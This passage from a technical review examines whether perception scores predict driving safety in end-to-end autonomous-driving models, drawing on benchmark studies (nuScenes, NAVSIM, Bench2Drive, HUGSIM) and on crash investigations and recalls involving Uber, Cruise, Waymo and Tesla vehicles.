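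A bigger limitation is that decision value covers only one decision, while a real car decides again a fraction of a second later. To test whether the sign holds over a longer drive, Pham Cong and Ho started closed-loop simulations in nuPlan from moments where the higher resolution had changed PDM-Closed's loss. They used the higher resolution for the first step only, then compared the next 8 seconds with a run that used the lower resolution throughout. In 123 of the 193 complete pairs, both runs had the same safety loss. In the other 70, the direction of the difference matched the sign of the decision value in 40, or 57.1%. The 95% interval runs from 40.5% to 73.2%, so the single-step sign may be unrelated to the outcome of the drive or moderately predictive of it.

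In CARLA, the effect of a single frame was indistinguishable from random variation between runs. Using the higher resolution for that frame changed the braking loss over the next 8 seconds by a median of 83, but two runs of the same low-resolution system differed by a median of 63. Only 6 of 172 changes were larger than 95% of those chance differences, and chance alone would produce about 9.

Using the higher resolution throughout a drive is a fairer test of whether it helps. Over 219 CARLA routes, a car with low-resolution perception scored 4.2 Driving Score points below one given the true objects. The higher resolution recovered 0.9 of those points, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.5. In Pham Cong and colleagues' separate CARLA test, raising the resolution from 320 to 960 pixels reduced missed braking from 0.44 to 0.33 episodes per run and needless hard braking from 4.25 to 3.97. Preventable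 collisions fell from 1.5% to 1.1% of runs, a difference of about two collisions in 465 runs.

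## Perception scores in end-to-end driving models

In most of the systems described so far, the planner receives only a list of boxes or a map. In an end-to-end model, the part that plans can use anything the rest of the network has computed.

### Detection as a training aid

Most end-to-end models still learn to detect objects or label the road. A recorded human path supplies only a few waypoints per frame to learn from, so developers add auxiliary tasks, such as detection and segmentation, that come with far more labels. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the usual form of the training loss:

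L = L_perception + β × L_planning

where β sets the weight of planning. SparseDrive, a camera-based model, adds up five losses, for detecting objects, mapping the road, predicting other road users' movements, planning and estimating depth.

Models differ in what the planner does with the perception results. In VAD, the planner uses the network's internal descriptions of objects and map elements. In ParaDrive, perception and planning are separate branches that use the same features, a grid of numbers describing the surroundings from above. ParaDrive's planner does not receive the detected bounding boxes, so a developer could delete the detection branch after training without changing how the car drives.

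In a model like ParaDrive, a detection score measures how well one branch can find objects in features that the planner also uses, rather than the quality of the planner's input. The planner may ignore an object that the detector finds, or react to one that the detector misses. The score could still predict driving performance, because features that make objects easy to find may also make planning easier.

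Training on extra tasks can also raise some perception scores while lowering others. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) compares training on detection, road maps and occupancy separately with training on all three together. The combined training raised detection mAP from 0.121 to 0.131 but lowered NDS from 0.191 to 0.177 and occupancy mIoU from 0.205 to 0.191.

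### SparseDrive with a different detection loss

Liao and colleagues added a loss based on EC-IoU to SparseDrive's object-detection training, changed nothing else, and measured the effect on its planned paths. EC-IoU gives more weight to the side of an object that faces the ego vehicle. Each figure below is the average of ten training runs, tested open-loop on nuScenes.

| Detection loss | NDS | IoU of matched boxes | EC-IoU of matched boxes | Collision rate | Distance from human path |
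|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43 | 43.97 | 42.46 | 0.111% | 0.59 m |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68 | 43.67 | 43.15 | 0.086% | 0.60 m |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46 | 43.51 | 43.25 | 0.078% | 0.60 m |

NDS and ordinary IoU rank the three versions in the reverse order of the collision rate, while EC-IoU ranks them in the same order as the collision rate. In one recorded scene where another car cut in, the modified model slowed earlier and then sped up more decisively, which was closer to what the human driver did.

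However, the collision figures are uncertain because they rest on few collisions. nuScenes has about 6,000 validation frames, so the drop from 0.111% to 0.078% is about two frames per run, or roughly 67 collisions against 47 over ten runs. If those collisions were independent, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance. The real uncertainty is larger because one bad plan usually affects several neighbouring frames. The recorded traffic also can't react to the planned driving. Still, a developer who chose by NDS would have picked the version with the most collisions.

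### Features copied from a larger model

In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a result that at first seems to favour perception scores. Their method, ViRA, trains a driving model to make its internal features more like those of a large image network. The large network is not used when the car drives, so the model runs as fast as before. As a control, they also copied features from a network with random weights.

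They applied this to TransFuser, which has auxiliary branches for segmentation and detection. The table gives its mIoU on a bird's-eye-view map and its score on the planning benchmark NAVSIM. The last column is for versions of TransFuser trained without perception labels.

| Features copied from | mIoU | Driving score, with perception labels | Driving score, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
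| Random network | 30.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| SAM3 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| DVGT | 39.1 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| DINOv3 | 39.4 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

mIoU and the driving score both rose with DVGT, a network pre-trained on driving data, and both fell with the random network. But SAM3 raised the driving score as much as DVGT did, while raising mIoU by only 0.5 points, compared with DVGT's 2.7. DINOv3 had the highest mIoU and the lowest driving score of the five pre-trained networks in the study. The five driving scores are within half a point of each other, so this mismatch may be chance. The SAM3 result is harder to dismiss, because it means most of the gain in driving required almost no gain in mIoU.

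The five rows are in the same order by mIoU as by the last column. Oddly, mIoU matches that column better than it matches the driving performance of the models it was measured on. This is probably because mIoU reflects the quality of the copied features, which matters most when the model has no labels to make up for poor features. Zhang and colleagues describe the two orders as broadly similar across all the networks they tried.

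Pedestrians also contribute almost nothing to the mIoU figures, which average seven classes. The pedestrian and static-object classes both score below 0.5 out of 100 with every network. The mIoU gain from DVGT came mostly from vehicles, whose IoU rose from 27.1 to 33.4, and lane centre lines. The driving gain came largely from staying on the road, where the sub-score rose from 89.6 to 94.1. The collision-avoidance sub-score rose only from 97.1 to 97.7.

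The study's best planner had no perception score. It was a version of DiffusionDrive, which generates paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. Zhang and colleagues copied DINOv3's features into it and dropped its perception labels. This version scored 92.3 on NAVSIM, while versions with labels scored between 91.3 and 91.9, depending on the image network. The gap is too small to show that labels do harm, but the planner clearly did not need them to reach a comparable score.

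### One set of features, five planners

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, varied the planner's input. Their network builds a grid of 100 by 100 cells around the car, and an auxiliary branch detects objects in it. They gave the planner either the whole grid or a compressed version that leaves out the cells far to the left and right and merges blocks of neighbouring cells. They tested each planner in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA.

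| What the planner reads | Cells | Routes completed without an infraction | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 10,000 | 36% | 1.45 m |
| Sides removed | 6,000 | 42% | 1.53 m |
| Sides removed, blocks of 2 × 2 | 1,500 | 48% | 1.43 m |
| Sides removed, blocks of 4 × 4 | 375 | 57% | 1.43 m |
| Sides removed, blocks of 5 × 5 | 240 | 41% | 1.73 m |

Before training these planners, Holtz and colleagues froze the part of the network that builds the grid. The detection branch therefore received the same features for every planner, so no score based on it could have explained why one planner succeeded on 36% of the routes and another on 57%. The open-loop error also hardly differed between those two.

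Their explanation is that a detector finds a car by looking at the cells around one spot, where finer cells help it place the box, while a planner has to use the whole grid. A larger grid gives the planner more chances to rely on irrelevant features that happened to coincide with braking or turning in the training data. In one example, the planner that read the whole grid attended to distant cells and ran a red light, although it was also attending strongly to the traffic light. Hiding the side cells from an already trained planner raised its success rate from 36% to 41%.

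### Driving with the cameras blanked

Planning scores on nuScenes have these problems too, even though they measure the planned path itself. Zhai and colleagues' model without sensors, which planned paths closer to the human driver's than camera-based models did, took the car's recent path as an input. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) removed that input as well. Their Ego-MLP receives only the car's velocity, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two leading models, UniAD and VAD, and added a measure of how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road.

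| Model | Distance from human path | Collision rate | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

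UniAD and VAD match Ego-MLP only when their planners also receive the car's own motion. Li and colleagues replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. Its NDS fell from 45.5 to 0 and its map accuracy also fell to 0, but the distance between its planned path and the human driver's path grew only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. With simulated glare, NDS fell by about 4 points and the collision rate fell slightly, from 0.33% to 0.26%. When they kept the original images but halved the speed reported to the planner, the distance grew to 3.19 metres.

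So VAD's detector was working, but its planner mostly didn't use the result. About 74% of nuScenes is driving straight, where carrying on as before is usually right. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, call this driving by inertia. They argue that the data are only part of the cause, because many models also mix the car's motion into the visual features early, which lets the planner avoid the harder job of interpreting the scene. Their model plans once without the car's motion and once mainly from it, then combines the two plans.

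Because most test frames show straight driving, average scores also obscure the value of perception on turns. When Li and colleagues added a road-mapping task to a simple camera-only planner, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, but its rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only about 13% of the test frames, so they have little effect on the average.

It is also easy to lower a model's collision rate while making its driving worse in other ways. UniAD has an optional last step that moves the planned path away from other road users. This step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%, but road-edge crossings rose from 1.7% to 7.8%.

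### NAVSIM

Researchers responded by building harder planning tests. NAVSIM uses recorded drives from the nuPlan dataset, but it doesn't compare the planned path with the human one. A simple vehicle model follows the path for four seconds, and a set of rules scores the result. The current version of the score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which is the score behind the ViRA figures:

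EPDMS = (no at-fault collision × on the drivable area × right direction × obeys traffic lights) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort₁ + 2 × comfort₂) / 16

The four terms in the first bracket are penalties. Each is 1 if the path obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it, though the collision and direction terms can also be ½. The other terms run from 0 to 1. A path that breaks no rule, makes 80% of the possible progress and fails one comfort test scores (4 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 0)/16, or 0.81. A path that leaves the road scores 0, the same as one that hits a pedestrian. If the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, the violation doesn't lower the score.

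ViRA's record EPDMS is 1.9 points higher than that of Discrete-WAM, the runner-up in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Discrete-WAM scores slightly better on avoiding collisions (98.5 to 98.3) and clearly better on staying on the road (98.2 to 96.8). ViRA scores better on progress (98.2 to 90.5), and that difference alone is worth about 2.3 points because progress has a weight of 5/16 in the formula. A higher EPDMS can therefore go with slightly more collisions.

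A single planned path still can't show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage for this. They rebuilt each scene from its photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can draw it from new viewpoints. They then rendered camera images from a range of places where a car might be after four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was. The model plans again from each of these, and the score is

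combined score = s₁ × Σ wᵢ s₂ᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp( −dᵢ² / 0.2 )

where s₁ is the EPDMS of the first path, s₂ᵢ is the EPDMS from starting point i, and dᵢ is the distance from that point to the end of the first path. With d in metres, a starting point half a metre away counts 29% as much as one at the exact spot, and one a metre away counts less than 1%. Because the images exist before the test begins, nobody has to run a simulator.

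Relying only on the car's own motion worked on nuScenes but does not work on navhard, the set of hard scenes that Cao and colleagues chose for the public leaderboard. A model that knows only the car's own motion scores 14.1 on navhard, while the best model that drives from sensors scored 54.5 in March 2026.

Cao and colleagues also used 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator to test how well their score predicts closed-loop results. The correlation was 0.89 for the two-stage score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage and almost none for distance from the human path. By the formula used earlier for misordered pairs, adding the second stage reduces the share of planner pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 19% to 15%. However, all 83 planners received the true positions of objects and a perfect map, so the experiment supports NAVSIM as a test of planning but not as a test of planning from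 cameras.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Cao and colleagues ran one camera-based version of TransFuser on three sets of images and scored both its segmentation and its plans.

| Images | mIoU | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, from the same positions | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, from shifted positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering lowered the model's road-labeling score (mIoU) by 8.4 points but hardly affected its plans. Moving the car away from the human driver's path to an unfamiliar position lowered its planning score (EPDMS) by 16.8 points, even though mIoU hardly changed.

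### Bench2Drive and HUGSIM

Bench2Drive's routes cover 44 kinds of situation, such as merging or giving way to an ambulance, and other traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. Models that did well on nuScenes did badly on Bench2Drive. In results compiled by Wang and colleagues, UniAD had the smallest open-loop error of seven models, at 0.73 metres, and the second-lowest Driving Score, at 38. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest Driving Score, at 66. Under the benchmark's rules, UniAD completes 16% of the routes without an infraction, while Holtz and colleagues' final model completes 73%.

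CARLA's graphics don't look much like a real street. *HUGSIM* (2024) introduces a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real scenes by Gaussian splatting and draws new camera images at every step, wherever the car has gone. Its score is

HD-Score = share of route completed × average over all steps of [ no collision × on the drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 7 ]

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes the original NAVSIM as open-loop, the two-stage version as pseudo-closed-loop and Bench2Drive as fully closed-loop. The two-stage version might therefore agree better with closed-loop results than the original does. Zhang and colleagues' figures allow a rough check, because they ran each of three planners with and without copied features on all three tests below. The planners were trained only on NAVSIM data. Each cell gives the score without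 copied features first.

| Planner | NAVSIM, one stage | NAVSIM, two stages (navhard) | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 83.6 → 89.0 | 27.6 → 31.7 | 22.1 → 24.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 84.5 → 91.9 | 30.5 → 35.8 | 22.2 → 28.6 |
| RAP (simplified) | 72.8 → 83.7 | 32.8 → 49.2 | 7.3 → 10.3 |

Each planner improved on all three tests when it received the copied features, but which planner is best depends on the test. RAP with copied features has by far the highest two-stage score but the second-lowest HUGSIM score. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, the one-stage test ranks 14 in the same order as HUGSIM, while the two-stage test ranks only 8 in the same order.

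These disagreements mean that the 0.89 correlation Cao and colleagues found among planners with perfect perception may not hold for planners that use cameras. They don't refute that result, because they all involve RAP, which completed only about a tenth of its routes in HUGSIM. RAP may have had a problem in the unfamiliar simulator that has little to do with its planning in general.

NAVSIM detected an improvement that the older open-loop error missed. When Holtz and colleagues trained their model on its data, merging blocks of cells raised the model's NAVSIM score from 85.6 to 86.6. The same change raised closed-loop success on Bench2Drive from 42% to 57%, so the NAVSIM score moved in the right direction, but its gain was small by comparison.

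Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive across eight models and found a rank correlation of 0.90. They also compared parts of the NAVSIM score with Bench2Drive's Driving Score. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, while avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45, which could be chance with so few models. The collision sub-scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, which makes the models hard to tell apart. The Driving Score also rewards finishing the route, so the benchmarks agree partly because both reward cars that keep moving. Comparing the NAVSIM collision sub-score with collisions on Bench2Drive would be more useful for predicting harm, but the published Driving Scores don't separate out collisions.

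Wang and colleagues cite work by a Waymo team on scaling up data and computing power, which found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law within one family of models, but not across different architectures. Open-loop loss would therefore be more useful to a company improving its own system than to a public leaderboard comparing different designs.

### From simulation to the road

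Cao and colleagues state that they haven't shown a correlation between their score and driving on real roads. *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark built from real intersections, explains why such evidence is scarce. Researchers can't make the same traffic appear twice, and staging it would put other people at risk. A model trained in the benchmark would also need different sensors and a new link to the steering and brakes before it could drive a real car. Aich and colleagues avoided these problems by using a radio-controlled car, but their tests didn't include real traffic.

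*Sim2Val* (2025) comes closest to a road test, using recordings of an end-to-end model driving a real car. For each event, such as an intersection or a stop, the simulation replays two seconds of the recording and then lets the model drive for eight. Simulated and real values were highly correlated for measures that included the car's distance from the lane centre and from the nearest other road user. This is encouraging for closed-loop simulation, but the comparison covers only one model and everyday driving measures. It does not show whether a simulator, let alone an open-loop score, would correctly rank several models by how often they crash.

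## Perception failures in real crashes and recalls

Crash investigators start with an injury and trace it back through the driving system to find the fault. The detector may have missed or misclassified an object, and detection scores count both errors. Detection scores don't measure other faults, which may include giving too little weight to an object that the detector found or following a faulty rule in the planner. After a death in 2018 and a serious injury in 2023, investigators published enough of the cars' own data to tell all these kinds of fault apart.

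### Tempe, March 2018

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system from Uber and an operator at the wheel to intervene if necessary.

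The system's sensors picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact, and NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
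| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the SUV's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the past positions. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated objects classed as "other", which had no goal, as stationary. None of these rules produced a path across the road. The system could have predicted one from the movement of the woman crossing the road if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

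At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose to steer around the pedestrian to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system treated the situation as an emergency. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take control. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit of 7 m/s². Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The SUV hit her at about 39 mph.

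The SUV needed to brake much harder to stop in time as the system kept changing the object's class. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. By the braking formula from the earlier examples, allowing 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, it could have stopped by braking at only 2.9 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away, based on the recorded speeds, and needed to brake at 11 m/s², more than a car can usually manage. The suppression rule then made the impact worse, since braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 27 mph. For that, Uber would also have had to lift its limit on how quickly braking could increase.

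In the Tempe crash, the perception software detected the object but misclassified it. The error became deadly because of how the tracking and planning software handled it. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator was streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the vehicle was moving.

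Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they are a best case.

The error would barely have changed a benchmark score. If a detector failed to classify a pedestrian pushing a bicycle for 5.6 seconds of nuScenes, it would miss 11 boxes at two labelled frames a second. The validation set has about 6,000 frames with about 7 pedestrians in each, or 42,000 boxes, so recall for pedestrians would fall by 0.03 percentage points. A test set with many people pushing bicycles across roads could have exposed the weakness in classification. It would still not have shown that the system discarded her tracking history, because that happened after detection. A tracking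 test that counts broken tracks would have come closer to exposing that problem.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake even when it can't avoid a crash. Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Because Uber changed several parts at once, this estimate doesn't show how much better classification alone would have helped.

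### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of an unoccupied robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran her over, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's inquiry together with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two documents and criticised some of their conclusions.

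The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. She crossed its lane against the signal, and it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in that lane because it predicted she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman notes that California's rules require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. She then stopped in front of the Nissan. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's plan and not with each other.

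A Nissan hit a pedestrian 2.9 seconds before a robotaxi also hit her. Within a second of the first impact, the robotaxi was tracking her only intermittently. She landed in its lane, 6.55 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It did not send a command to brake until 0.25 seconds before impact, when it responded to something in the road that it had not identified. It had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

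Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. A driver typically needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard, and she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. But Exponent also calculated that a braking command at 0.78 seconds would have avoided contact completely. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which came two seconds before she landed. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was roughly 23 metres from where it would hit her, and braking at about 1.5 m/s² would have been enough to avoid her. To brake then, it would have needed a rule that treats a collision in the next lane as a reason to slow down.

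The dragging had a different cause. After an impact, the software used the object's latest track to work out which side of the car had been hit. The lidar sensors it relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore registered a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

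The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. It set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only when the software detected that the woman's body was making the wheels turn at different speeds. A side camera had her legs in view throughout.

The dragging resulted from an error in the pedestrian's estimated position, combined with a map error and a rule that let the car move after hitting someone. According to the analysis that Cruise published, the changes in her assigned class did not cause it, because the software responded in the same way to a collision with anything other than a vehicle or large object. Average precision penalises wrong positions, but public benchmarks consist of ordinary driving, so a detector could top every leaderboard without processing an image of a person lying against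 the bumper. Even if a benchmark included this crash, labelling two frames a second would give one or two frames between her landing and the impact.

### Poles, gates and stopped school buses

Most other records are recall filings. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update that the company reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The filings describe what the car did but often leave out which part of the software failed.

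Waymo's utility-pole recall is the clearest example of a system detecting an object but underestimating the harm of hitting it. In May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden pole at about 8 mph while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles the next month. According to its filing, the perception system had given the pole a low damage score, which is an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. The map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the road. A detection benchmark would have counted the pole as found, if it labelled poles at all.

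In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their earlier software was more likely to hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused injuries. The detector may have missed some barriers, since a hanging chain reflects few laser pulses, or the system may have detected them and rated them as harmless, as it did with the pole.

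Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company reported no collisions, so the cars had presumably located the buses well enough to drive around them. If so, the fault must lie either in recognising the lights and the stop arm or in the rule for responding to them. In both cases, a benchmark that scores only bounding boxes would count the bus as correctly detected.

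The update may not have worked. According to *NHTSA opened a recall query* in The Machine Record, an online register of such cases, NHTSA began to examine the remedy on 6 November 2026. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software. That is worrying, but the number of incidents before and after an update also depends on how far the cars drove in each period and how closely people were watching them.

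### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's recalls in 2026 mostly concern scenes where an object's meaning matters more than its position. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs announcing a closed ramp. In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, one over cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one over junctions where a person was directing traffic. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that both recalls followed a state ban on Waymo's freeway driving.

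The California Department of Motor Vehicles recorded three Waymo cars entering construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. A fourth car tried to pass a police cruiser that was deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. The Machine Record puts the number of vehicles recalled at 3,871, while Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 and calls that the whole fleet.

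The public accounts don't establish whether the cars missed the cones and signs or detected them and still planned a path through. Rivers writes that the cars "failed to stay stopped" for hand signals, which suggests that they stopped at first and then set off too early. This is slight evidence of a misread gesture or a faulty planning rule more than a failure to detect the officer. nuScenes has a class for traffic cones but none for gestures, so its scores could show that a detector misses cones but not that it misreads a raised hand.

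### Glare, fog and dust

Crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, are the best candidates for a simple failure to detect an object. NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). By July 2026, the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one fatal and another causing an injury. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, adds that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras in these crashes.

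Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two of its models. NHTSA has demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document because they may show what the company knew about the limits of cameras. The document's title, according to the Chinese summary, means "radar saves us". The investigation is at the last stage before NHTSA either closes it or seeks a recall. Until the crash data are public, a missed object is only the most likely explanation for the crashes, and a supervising driver also failed to prevent each one.

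A perception benchmark could have given warning of this fault if it had reported results separately for each condition. For example, Guo and colleagues' separate night-time results for nuScenes showed a drop in mAP that the overall score hid. Reporting glare, fog and dust separately would need enough recordings of each. A few minutes of poor detection in low sun would barely change a single average.

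Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns Teslas that ran red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the system misread the lights, which would be a classification error. Others complained that it did not stop fully, which could be either a perception or a planning fault. The ten object classes in nuScenes detection scores do not include traffic lights.

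NHTSA (2026) is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The file lists four incidents and no crashes, and it doesn't indicate whether the cars misread the signs or had the wrong limit in their software.

### Braking for nothing

Phantom braking, in which a car slows for no visible reason, is a common real-world example of the false positives that several task-aware metrics penalise. NHTSA opened an investigation into it in 2022, covering 695,000 Teslas, and closed it in July 2026. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), there were 300 reports when the investigation began, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022.

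NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. This is some of the best real-world support for treating a needless stop as less serious than a missed one, as Pham Cong and Ho's loss function does. It is weaker evidence about perception, because driver reports don't show whether the detector reported an object that wasn't there or the planner overreacted to a real one. Drivers may also have stopped complaining once they were used to the problem.

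A prolonged stop can be far more dangerous than a brief slowdown. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports to NHTSA, so the public can't tell whether the cars stopped because of a phantom object, another fault or the driver.

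### What crash counts reveal about perception

Crash totals are easier to find than causes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes in July 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance, four of them fatal. This count grows with the number of cars and the distance they drive, so it is not a crash rate. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn from them.

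A driving system can be engaged during a crash without being at fault. In one fatal crash in Texas, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a family's home. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. It would be a mistake to count that crash as a perception failure.

The crash record of Uber's test fleet before the Tempe crash gave no indication of how the software handled a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. In some of those 25, the test car may have braked for an object that wasn't there, and in others it may have been waiting at a light. The test car hit something in only two incidents. In one it hit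 a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and in the other the operator swerved and struck a parked car.

Studies of driverless fleets measure crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, found that the fleet had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The fleet's injury crash rate is an upper limit on the rate of injury crashes caused by perception errors. But it doesn't show how many detection errors did no harm because the planner was cautious or another driver gave way, or how much a better detector would reduce the remaining injuries.

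### Why the link remains unmeasured

To measure how injuries fall as a perception score rises, a researcher would need several versions of a driving system, each with a known score, its mileage and a record of the injuries caused by perception failures. Serious injuries are so rare that collecting enough data would take a long time. The 2023 crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles, according to Cruise. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the true injury rate runs from one per about 0.9 million miles to one per about 200 million.

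If the true injury rate were one per five million miles and a better detector halved it, each version would have to drive about 115 million miles before the expected gap, 23 injuries against 11.5, became statistically significant. A fleet of 4,488 cars averaging 100 miles a day would need more than eight months to drive that far with each version. Developers update their software much more often than that, and an update usually changes the planner and the maps as well as the detector, so researchers could not attribute even a clear fall in injuries to perception alone.

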